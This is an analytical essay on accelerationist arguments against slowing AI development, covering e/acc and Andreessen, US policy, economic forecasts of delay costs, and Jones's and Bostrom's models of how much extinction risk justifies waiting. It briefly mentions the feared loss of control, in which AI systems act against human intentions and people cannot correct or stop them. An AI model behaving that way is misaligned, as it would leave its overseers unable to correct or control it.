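# Accelerationist arguments against slowing AI development: the cost of delay, competition with China, chip exports and startups

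## Who the accelerationists are and what they argue against

Accelerationists hold that companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as they can, or at least that nobody should slow them down on purpose. Their opponents want more time, in most cases because they fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Accelerationism in its current form started on Twitter in 2022. By July 2025 several of its demands had become United States government policy, though the officials who adopted them had quite different reasons from the people who first made them.

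Much of the dispute depends on how companies make AI models. They train a model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips, and they need more chips afterwards to run it for customers. The processing power used for both is called compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, which they cannot later take back, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

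In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander divides the AI industry into three layers: compute, models, and the applications built on those models. The division is useful because a rule for one layer may barely affect the others.

### From Twitter to federal policy

The founders called their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc. A pseudonymous account, Beff Jezos, introduced it in a tweet in May 2022, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes other users asking what it was. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI catastrophe among its main worries. It also borrows from an older school of thought around the British philosopher Nick Land, who treats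 capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society. The founders were hostile to effective altruism from early on. In an audio conversation in March 2023, preserved in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that they had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

Jezos had set out the doctrine in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from thermodynamics. On this account, matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Living things do this well, and those that copy themselves do it better, so evolution follows. Intelligence then helps organisms find resources, and markets do the same for a whole civilization by moving resources to the organizations that use them best. Jezos argues that regulators cannot steer a system this complicated, because they see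 too little of it and reason about it too crudely, and that their attempts reduce the variety of experiments adaptation needs. In support, Jezos cites Fisher's theorem from population genetics, which holds that a population's average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within it. Jezos concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence.

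The last step is the weak one, because even if the universe favors civilizations that use a lot of energy, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because a decaying body also serves the cycles of nature. The appeal to Fisher also has a gap, because selection works by letting failures die out, which doesn't help if a single failure could kill everyone. The complaint about regulators doesn't depend on the physics, and later accelerationists kept it.

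Marc Andreessen made a case for accelerationism that doesn't rely on entropy. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that intelligence improves nearly everything people care about, from health to income to science, and that building AI is a moral obligation because it adds to the supply of intelligence. He compared the people asking for regulation to the alliance behind American prohibition, which included sincere supporters ("Baptists") and profiteers ("bootleggers"), and said the profiteers won. In AI, he argued, the bootleggers are the heads of large companies who want the government to protect them from startups and open-weight competitors. He also said the greatest risk of all is that China achieves AI dominance before the West does.

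Andreessen briefly dismissed the risk of losing control of AI. He wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that the people who fear it cannot name a test that would prove them wrong. Asking for a test is fair, but the claim about life is much weaker, since a machine does not have to be alive to pursue an objective that nobody intended. The one danger he accepted was that bad people will do bad things with AI, which he thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could handle.

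In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen (2023) adopted the movement's name for the position and declared his belief in accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that preventing AI that could have saved those people is "a form of murder". He put Beff Jezos near the top of his list of "patron saints". But Andreessen insists that technology and markets work for human beings, whereas Jezos looks forward to intelligence leaving biology behind.

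The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, all framed around the race against China. In the preamble, reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Much of the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) resembles Andreessen's essay. It directs agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding, to speed up permits for data centers and to encourage open-weight models. But the administration differed from him on loss of control. It conceded that experts poorly understand the inner workings of frontier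 models, and it recommended federal research on how to interpret and control them.

### People with different reasons for speed

Opponents tend to treat all these people as one group. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what would change their minds about a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI development.

Very little would persuade a believer in e/acc to support slowing AI development. If the growth of technology and intelligence is good in itself, it does not help to show that China would slow down too. It also does not help much to show that humans would fare better by waiting, because beff gives humans no special standing.

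Investors who speak for startups, which Andreessen Horowitz calls Little Tech, base their case on human welfare and fair competition. Evidence could in principle change their minds. A slowdown that prevented more deaths than it caused would answer the charge that delay is murder, and a rule that spared small companies would answer much of the rest. These investors also have money at stake. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own, although he gets richer the more AI succeeds. The criticism is fair, since Andreessen wrote that anyone paid to worry about AI is probably a bootlegger. But neither remark refutes the arguments of the people it targets.

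Officials who want to beat China value speed as a means to that end. In September 2026 Trump was still warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). This objection is more conditional than it sounds, because it depends on what China does. These officials also don't oppose regulation as such, and are willing to restrict a company's sales when the restriction hurts a rival country.

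Chip sellers simply want to sell more chips, and the largest of them, Nvidia, lobbies for permission to sell advanced ones to China. This puts them at odds with another group, which wants fast AI development at home and strict export controls (government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a license for them). Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the people who care most about the race with China spend most of their energy on export controls and some on fighting state laws that burden users of AI. Alexander, who favors modest safety rules, finds it incoherent to oppose such rules for fear of losing the race while supporting chip sales to China. He names David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, as someone who did both.

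The US administration's own plan awkwardly combines both sides of this divide. It refers to "denying our foreign adversaries access" to compute, and it proposes checking the location of exported chips and adding controls on parts for chip-making machines. But it also urges companies to export American AI, including hardware, to every country willing to join an American alliance. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, read the plan as a turn toward spreading American technology even at the risk that some of it reaches China, the trade journal WorldECR (2025) reported.

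### What they oppose

Accelerationists oppose at least five different measures, though they often write as if these were one. An argument that works against one measure can fail against another.

The most drastic is a pause, in which some kind of AI development stops altogether for a time. If only American companies stopped, Chinese ones could use the time to catch up, but most advocates don't want a US-only pause. The campaign group Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten treats as the extreme end of the movement, primarily asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Competition with China is an argument against that proposal only if China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat.

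Pacing is milder than a pause on all AI work, because frontier research continues below full speed while people go on using and spreading the AI that already exists. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI if the need arose. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower gains in capability, the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called him the most annoying CEO in the country. The argument from lost benefits is weaker against pacing than against a full pause, because pacing delays only the gains that would have come from newer models. The US government wrote in 2025 that slow adoption, rather than a shortage of models, was holding AI back. If that is still true, a modest delay at the frontier would sacrifice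 fewer benefits than accelerationist rhetoric suggests.

Licensing would require a developer to get the government's approval before training or releasing a frontier model. This measure best fits Andreessen's story about bootleggers, since a company that already has a license gains whenever a competitor fails to get one. Sacks, by then out of office, also rejected an approval regime in September 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause. He had no objection to the companies slowing down voluntarily, as long as they stopped asking for something in return.

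Some state AI laws regulate the largest developers, and others regulate institutions that use AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers and focus on published safety policies, whistleblower protection and tests for catastrophic dangers, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, applies to schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. They must assess their systems for discrimination every year and let people appeal. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the first kind of law costs frontier developers very little and that the second could overwhelm small firms. Complaints about "state AI regulation" are hard to evaluate when critics don't specify which kind they mean. Many accelerationists would prefer preemption, a federal law or policy that overrides state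 laws.

Limits on data centers, such as local bans, refused permits and long environmental reviews, can restrict compute by keeping companies from building the facilities that would house their chips. People who support these limits may care about water or air and have no view on AI risk. The US federal government complained in its plan that permitting rules made it "almost impossible" to build fast enough. It proposed to exempt many data center projects from full environmental review and to open federal land to them. If compute decides who leads in AI, these limits affect competition with China more directly than the other four measures do. They could also hurt startups by making compute scarcer and more expensive, though zoning rules aren't designed to protect large companies like Google from competitors.

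Only a pause and pacing are intended to slow AI. The other measures may slow it as a side effect, or hardly at all, so anyone who opposes them for slowing AI has to show that they do.

Accelerationists make three arguments against all these measures. The first is that delay leaves people without income, inventions and medical treatments that AI would have brought them sooner. The second is that delay favors China, because Chinese developers will keep going while American ones hold back, and the country that leads in AI will gain economic and military power over the other. The third is that regulation hurts new firms, because large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a startup out of business, so the rules protect the companies that lawmakers meant to restrain.

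## What a delay in AI would cost the economy

The argument from lost benefits is that AI will make people much richer, that a slowdown would postpone the gains, and that people would never recover what they missed in the meantime. Accelerationists make the same argument about saving lives, but income is easier to count, and the published estimates of the delay cost (the benefits lost because AI capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would) deal mostly with income.

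Séb Krier argued in a June 2026 comment, which the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted, that a pause would sacrifice enormous cumulative value and leave more of the world in poverty, so "the evidentiary bar for delaying technological development should obviously be pretty high" (Krier, 2026). Krier was responding to a calculation by the economist Clancy in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*. Suppose American income per person grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for a single year, then returns to 2 percent. Everyone is 0.1 percent richer, or about $90 a year, from then on. Over 25 working years and 340 million people, this adds up to $765 billion. A small gain in life expectancy brings the total to about $1.2 trillion.

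Clancy was not writing about AI, and his calculation applies to a delay in AI only if the economy never catches up. He compares his imaginary economy to a runner who sprints briefly and then stays ahead. An economy that got AI later might instead eventually reach the same level of output as it would have without the delay.

### A worked example

Suppose AI raises US growth from 2 to 3 percent a year for ten years, after which growth returns to 2 percent. If the boost starts a year late, the delayed economy is about 1 percent smaller than the undelayed one after the first year, and stays about 1 percent smaller while both grow at 3 percent. In the eleventh year the delayed economy still grows at 3 percent while the other grows at 2, so it catches up, and the delay has no further effect on GDP. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so the delay costs about $300 billion in each of ten years, or $3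 trillion in all.

If the extra point of growth is permanent, the delayed economy stays 1 percent behind forever. The annual loss starts at the same $300 billion, but it grows with the economy and passes $700 billion in the thirtieth year. One can add up an endless series of losses by discounting them, which means giving less weight to later ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the total cost of the delay is a bit under $3 trillion if the boost lasts ten years and about $15 trillion if it is permanent. The policy and the first ten years are the same in both cases.

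Standard growth theory tends to support the first case. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for Anthropic's research institute, assumes that a one-time increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas without permanently raising its growth rate, because new ideas get harder to find. On that assumption, a delayed economy eventually catches up. Accelerationists reply that AI could do the research itself, and that the number of AI researchers could keep growing as fast as companies build chips.

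The post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a version of this reply. It argues that AI will eventually drive nearly all growth, so pausing it today would be like pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison is good, but it doesn't settle the question. If everything people later built on electricity had also come a year late, Americans today would be about 2 percent poorer, but if later inventors had made up the lost time, hardly anyone alive now would notice.

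The closest thing to a published estimate of the cost of delay comes from the research organization RAND. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated an economy in which AI agents can do human work and copy themselves. He ran the simulation 1,000 times up to 2045, drawing the uncertain assumptions at random, and estimated the value of this takeoff happening one year sooner. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the median estimate was 60 percent of a year's GDP, or about $1.4 trillion per month. The estimates varied widely, from 20 percent of GDP at the fifth percentile to 380 percent at the ninety-fifth.

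Sytsma assumed that the agents are safe and do what people want, and he says that rushing could undermine this. His method also has a problem, because he valued a one-year shift in the whole path of output, which includes the ordinary growth that would have happened without AI. At his baseline of 1.8 percent a year, that growth alone would account for roughly 15 to 20 percent of GDP, which is at least a quarter of the median figure and most of the low one.

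### What economists expect

Forecasts differ most on the first premise, that the gains will be large. Many of the lower forecasts come from multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI can profitably do by the average saving on that work, which gives roughly the rise in productivity.

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula to estimate that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. According to MIT Sloan, he estimated that AI could do nearly 20 percent of American work tasks, but that firms could profitably use it for only about a quarter of those, or 5 percent of all tasks. He combined that share with the savings researchers had measured in real workplaces. Anthropic's researchers later reached a far higher figure by studying how people use its model Claude at work. According to TIME, they estimated that the models of the day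 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, assuming that adoption is complete within a decade.

The two sides agree about how much work AI can affect, and *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) traces their disagreement to the time saved per task. Experiments suggest that people work 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while data from Claude suggest 9 to 12 times. The second figure looks too high for a whole economy, since people bring Claude the tasks it suits best. Korinek and colleagues work with Anthropic, but for now they assume a gain of 35 to 57 percent per task, close to what field trials have found. But Acemoglu was judging much weaker models, and a forecast as low as his would need new evidence now.

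Later forecasts are mostly higher. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, applied Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations. It projected that GDP would be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, so most of the boost to growth fades, much as in the first version of the worked example. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with a usual medium-run forecast of 2 percent. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent.

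Someone can give that answer and still take AI seriously. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve, so rapid progress since the survey doesn't settle the main dispute.

Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios for 2030 and decline to assign probabilities to them. In the first, GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the second it is 8.3 percent higher, and in the third it is 32 percent higher and the economy is growing at 15 percent a year. People who work in AI often expect something like the third. Amodei has talked of growth of 10 to 15 percent, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Open Philanthropy defines explosive growth as 30 percent a year, which would double world output every two or three years.

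Explosive growth is possible in theory. If machines can replace workers, an economy can use them to produce more and spend the proceeds on more machines, without running short of labor. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. That result depends heavily on how easily cheap, automated work can make up for a shortage of everything else.

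Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors, thinks it can't do so easily. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. For instance, AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but the company would still have to run trials on patients and build a factory. He expects such weak links to hold growth back for decades, although it might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them.

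In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree with technologists that AI's capabilities are exploding, but still call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They argue that it would require five conditions to hold at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on the goods that machines make. When automated goods become cheap, people may instead spend more of their income on things that machines can't supply, and those things then hold back total growth. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would still double incomes in about 15 years.

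The cost of a delay varies widely across these forecasts. In the first year, a one-year delay costs roughly the growth AI would have added that year to an economy of about $30 trillion.

| Forecast | Growth that AI adds per year | Output lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points | about $20 billion |
| Karger and colleagues, median, if AI accounts for all growth above 2 percent | 0.5 points | about $150 billion |
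| Moll and Imas, baseline | 2 to 3 points | $600 billion to $900 billion |
| Explosive growth | 28 points | over $8 trillion |

An accelerationist who expects explosive growth is therefore right to think that delay would be extremely expensive. But most economists don't expect explosive growth, so anyone who argues that delay would cost trillions also needs to defend the growth forecast behind that figure.

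### What the economic data show so far

The US economy is growing quickly. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported the government's revised estimate that it grew at an annualized rate of 4.3 percent from July through September. AI contributed a lot to this growth, mainly because companies spent so much to build it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, covered the first estimate, which put growth at 3.4 percent and showed investment in computers and related equipment rising at a 37.4 percent rate. Consumer spending also grew strongly. Some of the AI boom came at the expense of other economic activity, because data centers squeezed out home building and the United States imported many of the chips.

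This spending is a poor measure of what a delay would cost. A data center adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if no one becomes more productive by using it. If companies built fewer, some of the workers and materials would go elsewhere, a point Yglesias (2026) makes about resources now devoted to AI in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* The forecasting firm Capital Economics expects that a drop in AI investment could slow US growth but probably wouldn't cause a recession if demand for AI services holds up, according to *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (EconoTimes, 2026).

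Productivity is a better place to look for the benefits. Syverson (2026) finds that US productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to be the only original cause. In February the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that an AI productivity take-off was finally visible (Fortune, 2026). He cited a government revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Because the economy kept growing, the lower count implies more output per worker.

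Productivity growth looks much weaker after adjusting for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment, which can raise output per worker on its own. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series with this adjustment rose by just 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026. Ordinary labor productivity rose by about 2.5 percent over the same period. One year of a noisy series can't prove that AI has had no effect, but such slow growth is hard to reconcile with a take-off in productivity.

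Figures on business use of AI vary because they measure different things. In the Census Bureau's survey for late 2025, which Korinek and colleagues use, 18 percent of US firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an index from the payments company Ramp, in which 55.9 percent of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers don't represent US businesses as a whole, and the index counts a firm that pays for one subscription the same as a firm that has reorganized its work around AI.

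An August 2026 survey of companies by the consulting firm McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 80 percent of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive. Only 37 percent attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. This may be partly because people overestimate their own gains. Competition may also lead companies to pass some of the savings on to customers, in which case profits would understate the benefit.

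Another explanation for weak early numbers is what economists call the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend time and money reorganizing around a new technology, and the gains show up later. That could well be happening with AI. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios barely differ before 2027, so today's data can't show which one is coming. Even so, the data give no sign that a delay today would immediately cost the economy trillions.

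### Slowing research and slowing deployment

The second premise was that a slowdown postpones the gains, but that depends on what slows down. A research pause, like pacing, delays only the gains from newer models, while rules on how hospitals or employers use AI can delay the gains from existing ones. Limits on data centers can delay both kinds of gains.

Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that if AI "can do amazing things but nobody uses it," it would have no economic impact. Rough estimates from his paper with Jones and colleagues illustrate the point. In mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of the tasks in the economy, and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of the total. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks and people use it for 40 percent of that work, or 12 percent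 of the total.

If research stops but use still spreads to 40 percent, AI's reach stays at 14 percent and AI affects 5.6 percent of the economy's work, nearly half of what it would have affected with new models. If research continues but use stays at 10 percent, AI affects only 3 percent. New models matter more in the extreme scenario, where a research freeze would leave AI's reach at only a little over a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

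This calculation is rough, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The 14 percent figure is conservative and uses data from late 2025, so the models of December 2026 can probably do more. But people adopt AI faster when it improves. If firms are avoiding AI because current models are unreliable, adoption might never reach 40 percent without new models.

Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year weakens the case against a research pause, because it assumes no new models. If the estimate is right, companies could spend a decade collecting large gains from AI that already exists. Sytsma's simulations offer stronger support for opponents of a pause. When he restricted AI to tools that assist people, it added only 0.2 points to annual growth. Nearly all the benefit came from agents that can fully replace human workers. Current models already do some work as agents, but they are a long way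 from replacing everyone, so in his model a long research pause would give up most of the gains.

Investors would feel the effects sooner. *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), one investor's estimate, assumes that a pause would cut spending on training by 90 percent and that cheaper chips would encourage people to run existing models more. If AI is moderately central to the economy, it estimates that the S&P 500 would immediately fall by 22 percent if most of the value lies in deploying existing models, and by 31 percent if it depends on new ones. These estimates are high because they are based on the assumption that markets would otherwise come to expect growth of 30 percent a year by 2040. A fall in share prices also mostly reflects lower expectations of future profits, so it isn't a measure of lost output.

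Little careful work has been done on what a delay in AI would cost. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (September 2026), Guthmann asked how much benefit the world would lose each year if frontier training stopped while developers kept adapting existing models, and wrote that he had not seen a great analysis of it. The annual cost of a research pause would probably rise the longer it lasted, as companies ran out of new uses for the models they already had.

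### Who would lose from a delay

The third premise concerns who would have received the gains. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI, but total labor income is only 1.4 percent higher. Owners of capital receive about nine-tenths of the gain. In the extreme scenario they receive nearly all of it, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 percent to 45 percent.

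In the extreme scenario, the effect on workers also depends heavily on their jobs. Wages in office, professional and managerial jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and nearly 18 percent of these workers are unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are about a third higher, because AI can't yet do the physical work and a richer economy needs more of it. A delay might therefore give an accountant another year of good pay, but it would make an electrician wait longer for a large raise.

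The economy's total gain is almost three times what the office workers lose, so the government could compensate them and leave everyone else better off. It would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare. Korinek and colleagues point out that no transfer on this scale has ever followed a technological change. They also describe a less favorable case, in which AI replaces many workers without doing their jobs much better and compensation would use up 84 percent of the gains.

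Accelerationists can fairly respond that 2030 is too early to judge. In standard models, the first gains go to capital because building more machines takes time. Once firms have built them, competition pushes the return on capital back down and wages rise. A delay would postpone that rise in wages too. GDP also leaves out most of what people gain from using AI at home, and much of that gain goes to people who own no shares. Krier's concern about world poverty is harder to assess. Growth has lifted huge numbers of people out of poverty, but Karger and colleagues cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that AI could concentrate income in the richest countries and close off the routes by which poorer countries have caught up.

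Most of the job losses from AI are still only forecast. In a 2025 study reviewed by Karger and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it wasn't linked to whether firms had adopted AI. In McKinsey's survey, 39 percent of respondents expect AI to shrink their organization's workforce in the coming year. Last year, about twice as many expected cuts as now report having made them.

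A slowdown would help workers who lose their jobs to AI only if it made the transition more gradual. If AI development stopped for a year and then resumed at full speed, the same people would lose their jobs a year later and have just as much trouble finding new ones. Spreading the change over more years would give them longer to retrain and give growing industries time to hire them, though everyone else would wait longer for the gains from AI.

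## How much risk a delay must remove to be worth its cost

Even a delay that costs trillions of dollars is worth it if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, exceeds that cost. People on both sides reason this way when they argue carefully, and their disagreements are mostly about the numbers and whose lives to count.

### The rule for people now alive

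About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then result in 30 million more deaths, while human extinction would kill all 8 billion people. On lives alone, the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 30 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.6 percent.

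Half is a generous guess for the share of deaths AI would prevent. If it prevented only one in twenty, the threshold would fall to 0.04 points. New drugs need years of trials, so most of the deaths from a year's delay in AI would come later, but there would be just as many of them because the trials would also start a year later. The number would be lower only if something else was going to hold up the cures anyway.

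Counting years of life instead of lives can also change the answer, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the threshold would be about 0.1 points. If AI stopped aging, an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as a child, and the threshold would rise back to 0.4 points.

A delay must remove more risk still to make up for lost income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, a typical figure that economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. In the earlier worked example, a one-year delay cost the United States a bit under $3 trillion if AI's boost to growth was temporary and about $15 trillion if it was permanent. To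 offset those losses, the delay would have to remove a further 0.1 or 0.4 percentage points of risk, respectively, bringing the total to roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure for illustration, and he chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

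To compare consumption with survival, he uses the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption is an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption. Once the multiple reaches ten, the loss equals the gain and society should stop.

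How soon that happens depends on the utility function, a formula for how much well-being people get from consumption. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's level set to 1. Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

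When γ is 1, doubling people's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, however rich they already are. A year of life is then worth 6 + log c times consumption. This multiple reaches ten when log c reaches four, which means people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and society should accept the 33 percent chance that everyone dies during those years. But if the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2 percent risk each year, society should stop when the multiple reaches five. For Americans it is already six, so they shouldn't run the AI at all.

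When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. A person today has a utility of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7, so no amount of wealth can make life more than a sixth better. The multiple now rises much faster, reaching ten when people are 57 percent richer. Society should run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4 percent. When γ is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

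Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. With AI, either consumption grows by 10 percent a year or it becomes infinite at once, and people may also live to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
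|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the results near γ = 1 unappealing, because at exactly 1, society should accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Much of the economic literature uses higher values, at which wealth alone justifies only a small risk.

Longer lives justify taking more risk because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. With the discounting Jones uses, a mortality rate of 1 percent a year makes the future worth 50 years of life. Halving the mortality rate raises that to about 67. A 25 percent chance of losing everything would bring it back down to 50, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to about 25 percent. Accelerationists who want to defend a large gamble therefore have a stronger argument in medicine than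 in growth.

But Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas a one-year delay gives up only a year of its benefits. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait for as long as the risk can still be lowered. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and a pause turned out to be the best choice in some cases after all.

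### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and points out that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

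In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent, since (1 − x) × 1,400 would be greater than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

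Like Jones's cutoffs, the 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it says nothing about whether to wait five years. For that, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying of other causes. It pays to wait as long as the yearly fall in risk is bigger than the yearly chance of dying, multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. (A tiny correction allows for deaths after the launch.) This is the break-even rule again, applied year by year. These are some of the best waiting times Bostrom calculates:

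| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is useless if research makes no progress. If research progresses very fast, the wait is short because the work is soon finished. The wait is longest when the risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

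Bostrom's simplified death rate makes waiting look more dangerous than it is. To give people an average of 40 more years, he sets everyone's chance of dying at one in 40, or 2.5 percent, every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 0.75 percent, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The difference matters a lot for short delays. If the risk from AI is 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 2 points. At Bostrom's death rate, a year of waiting must remove about 2 points to be worth it, so the best wait is only 8 months. At the 0.75 percent rate, it must remove only about 0.6 points, and the best wait is closer to ten years, even allowing for the aging of today's population.

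The correction matters less if superintelligence would also make life much better. Bostrom considers a case in which life afterwards is twice as good and people discount the future at 3 percent a year. With the same risk and rate of research, his death rate implies launching immediately, while the real one implies waiting a little over two years. People lose more by waiting here because even those who survive the delay miss some of the better life.

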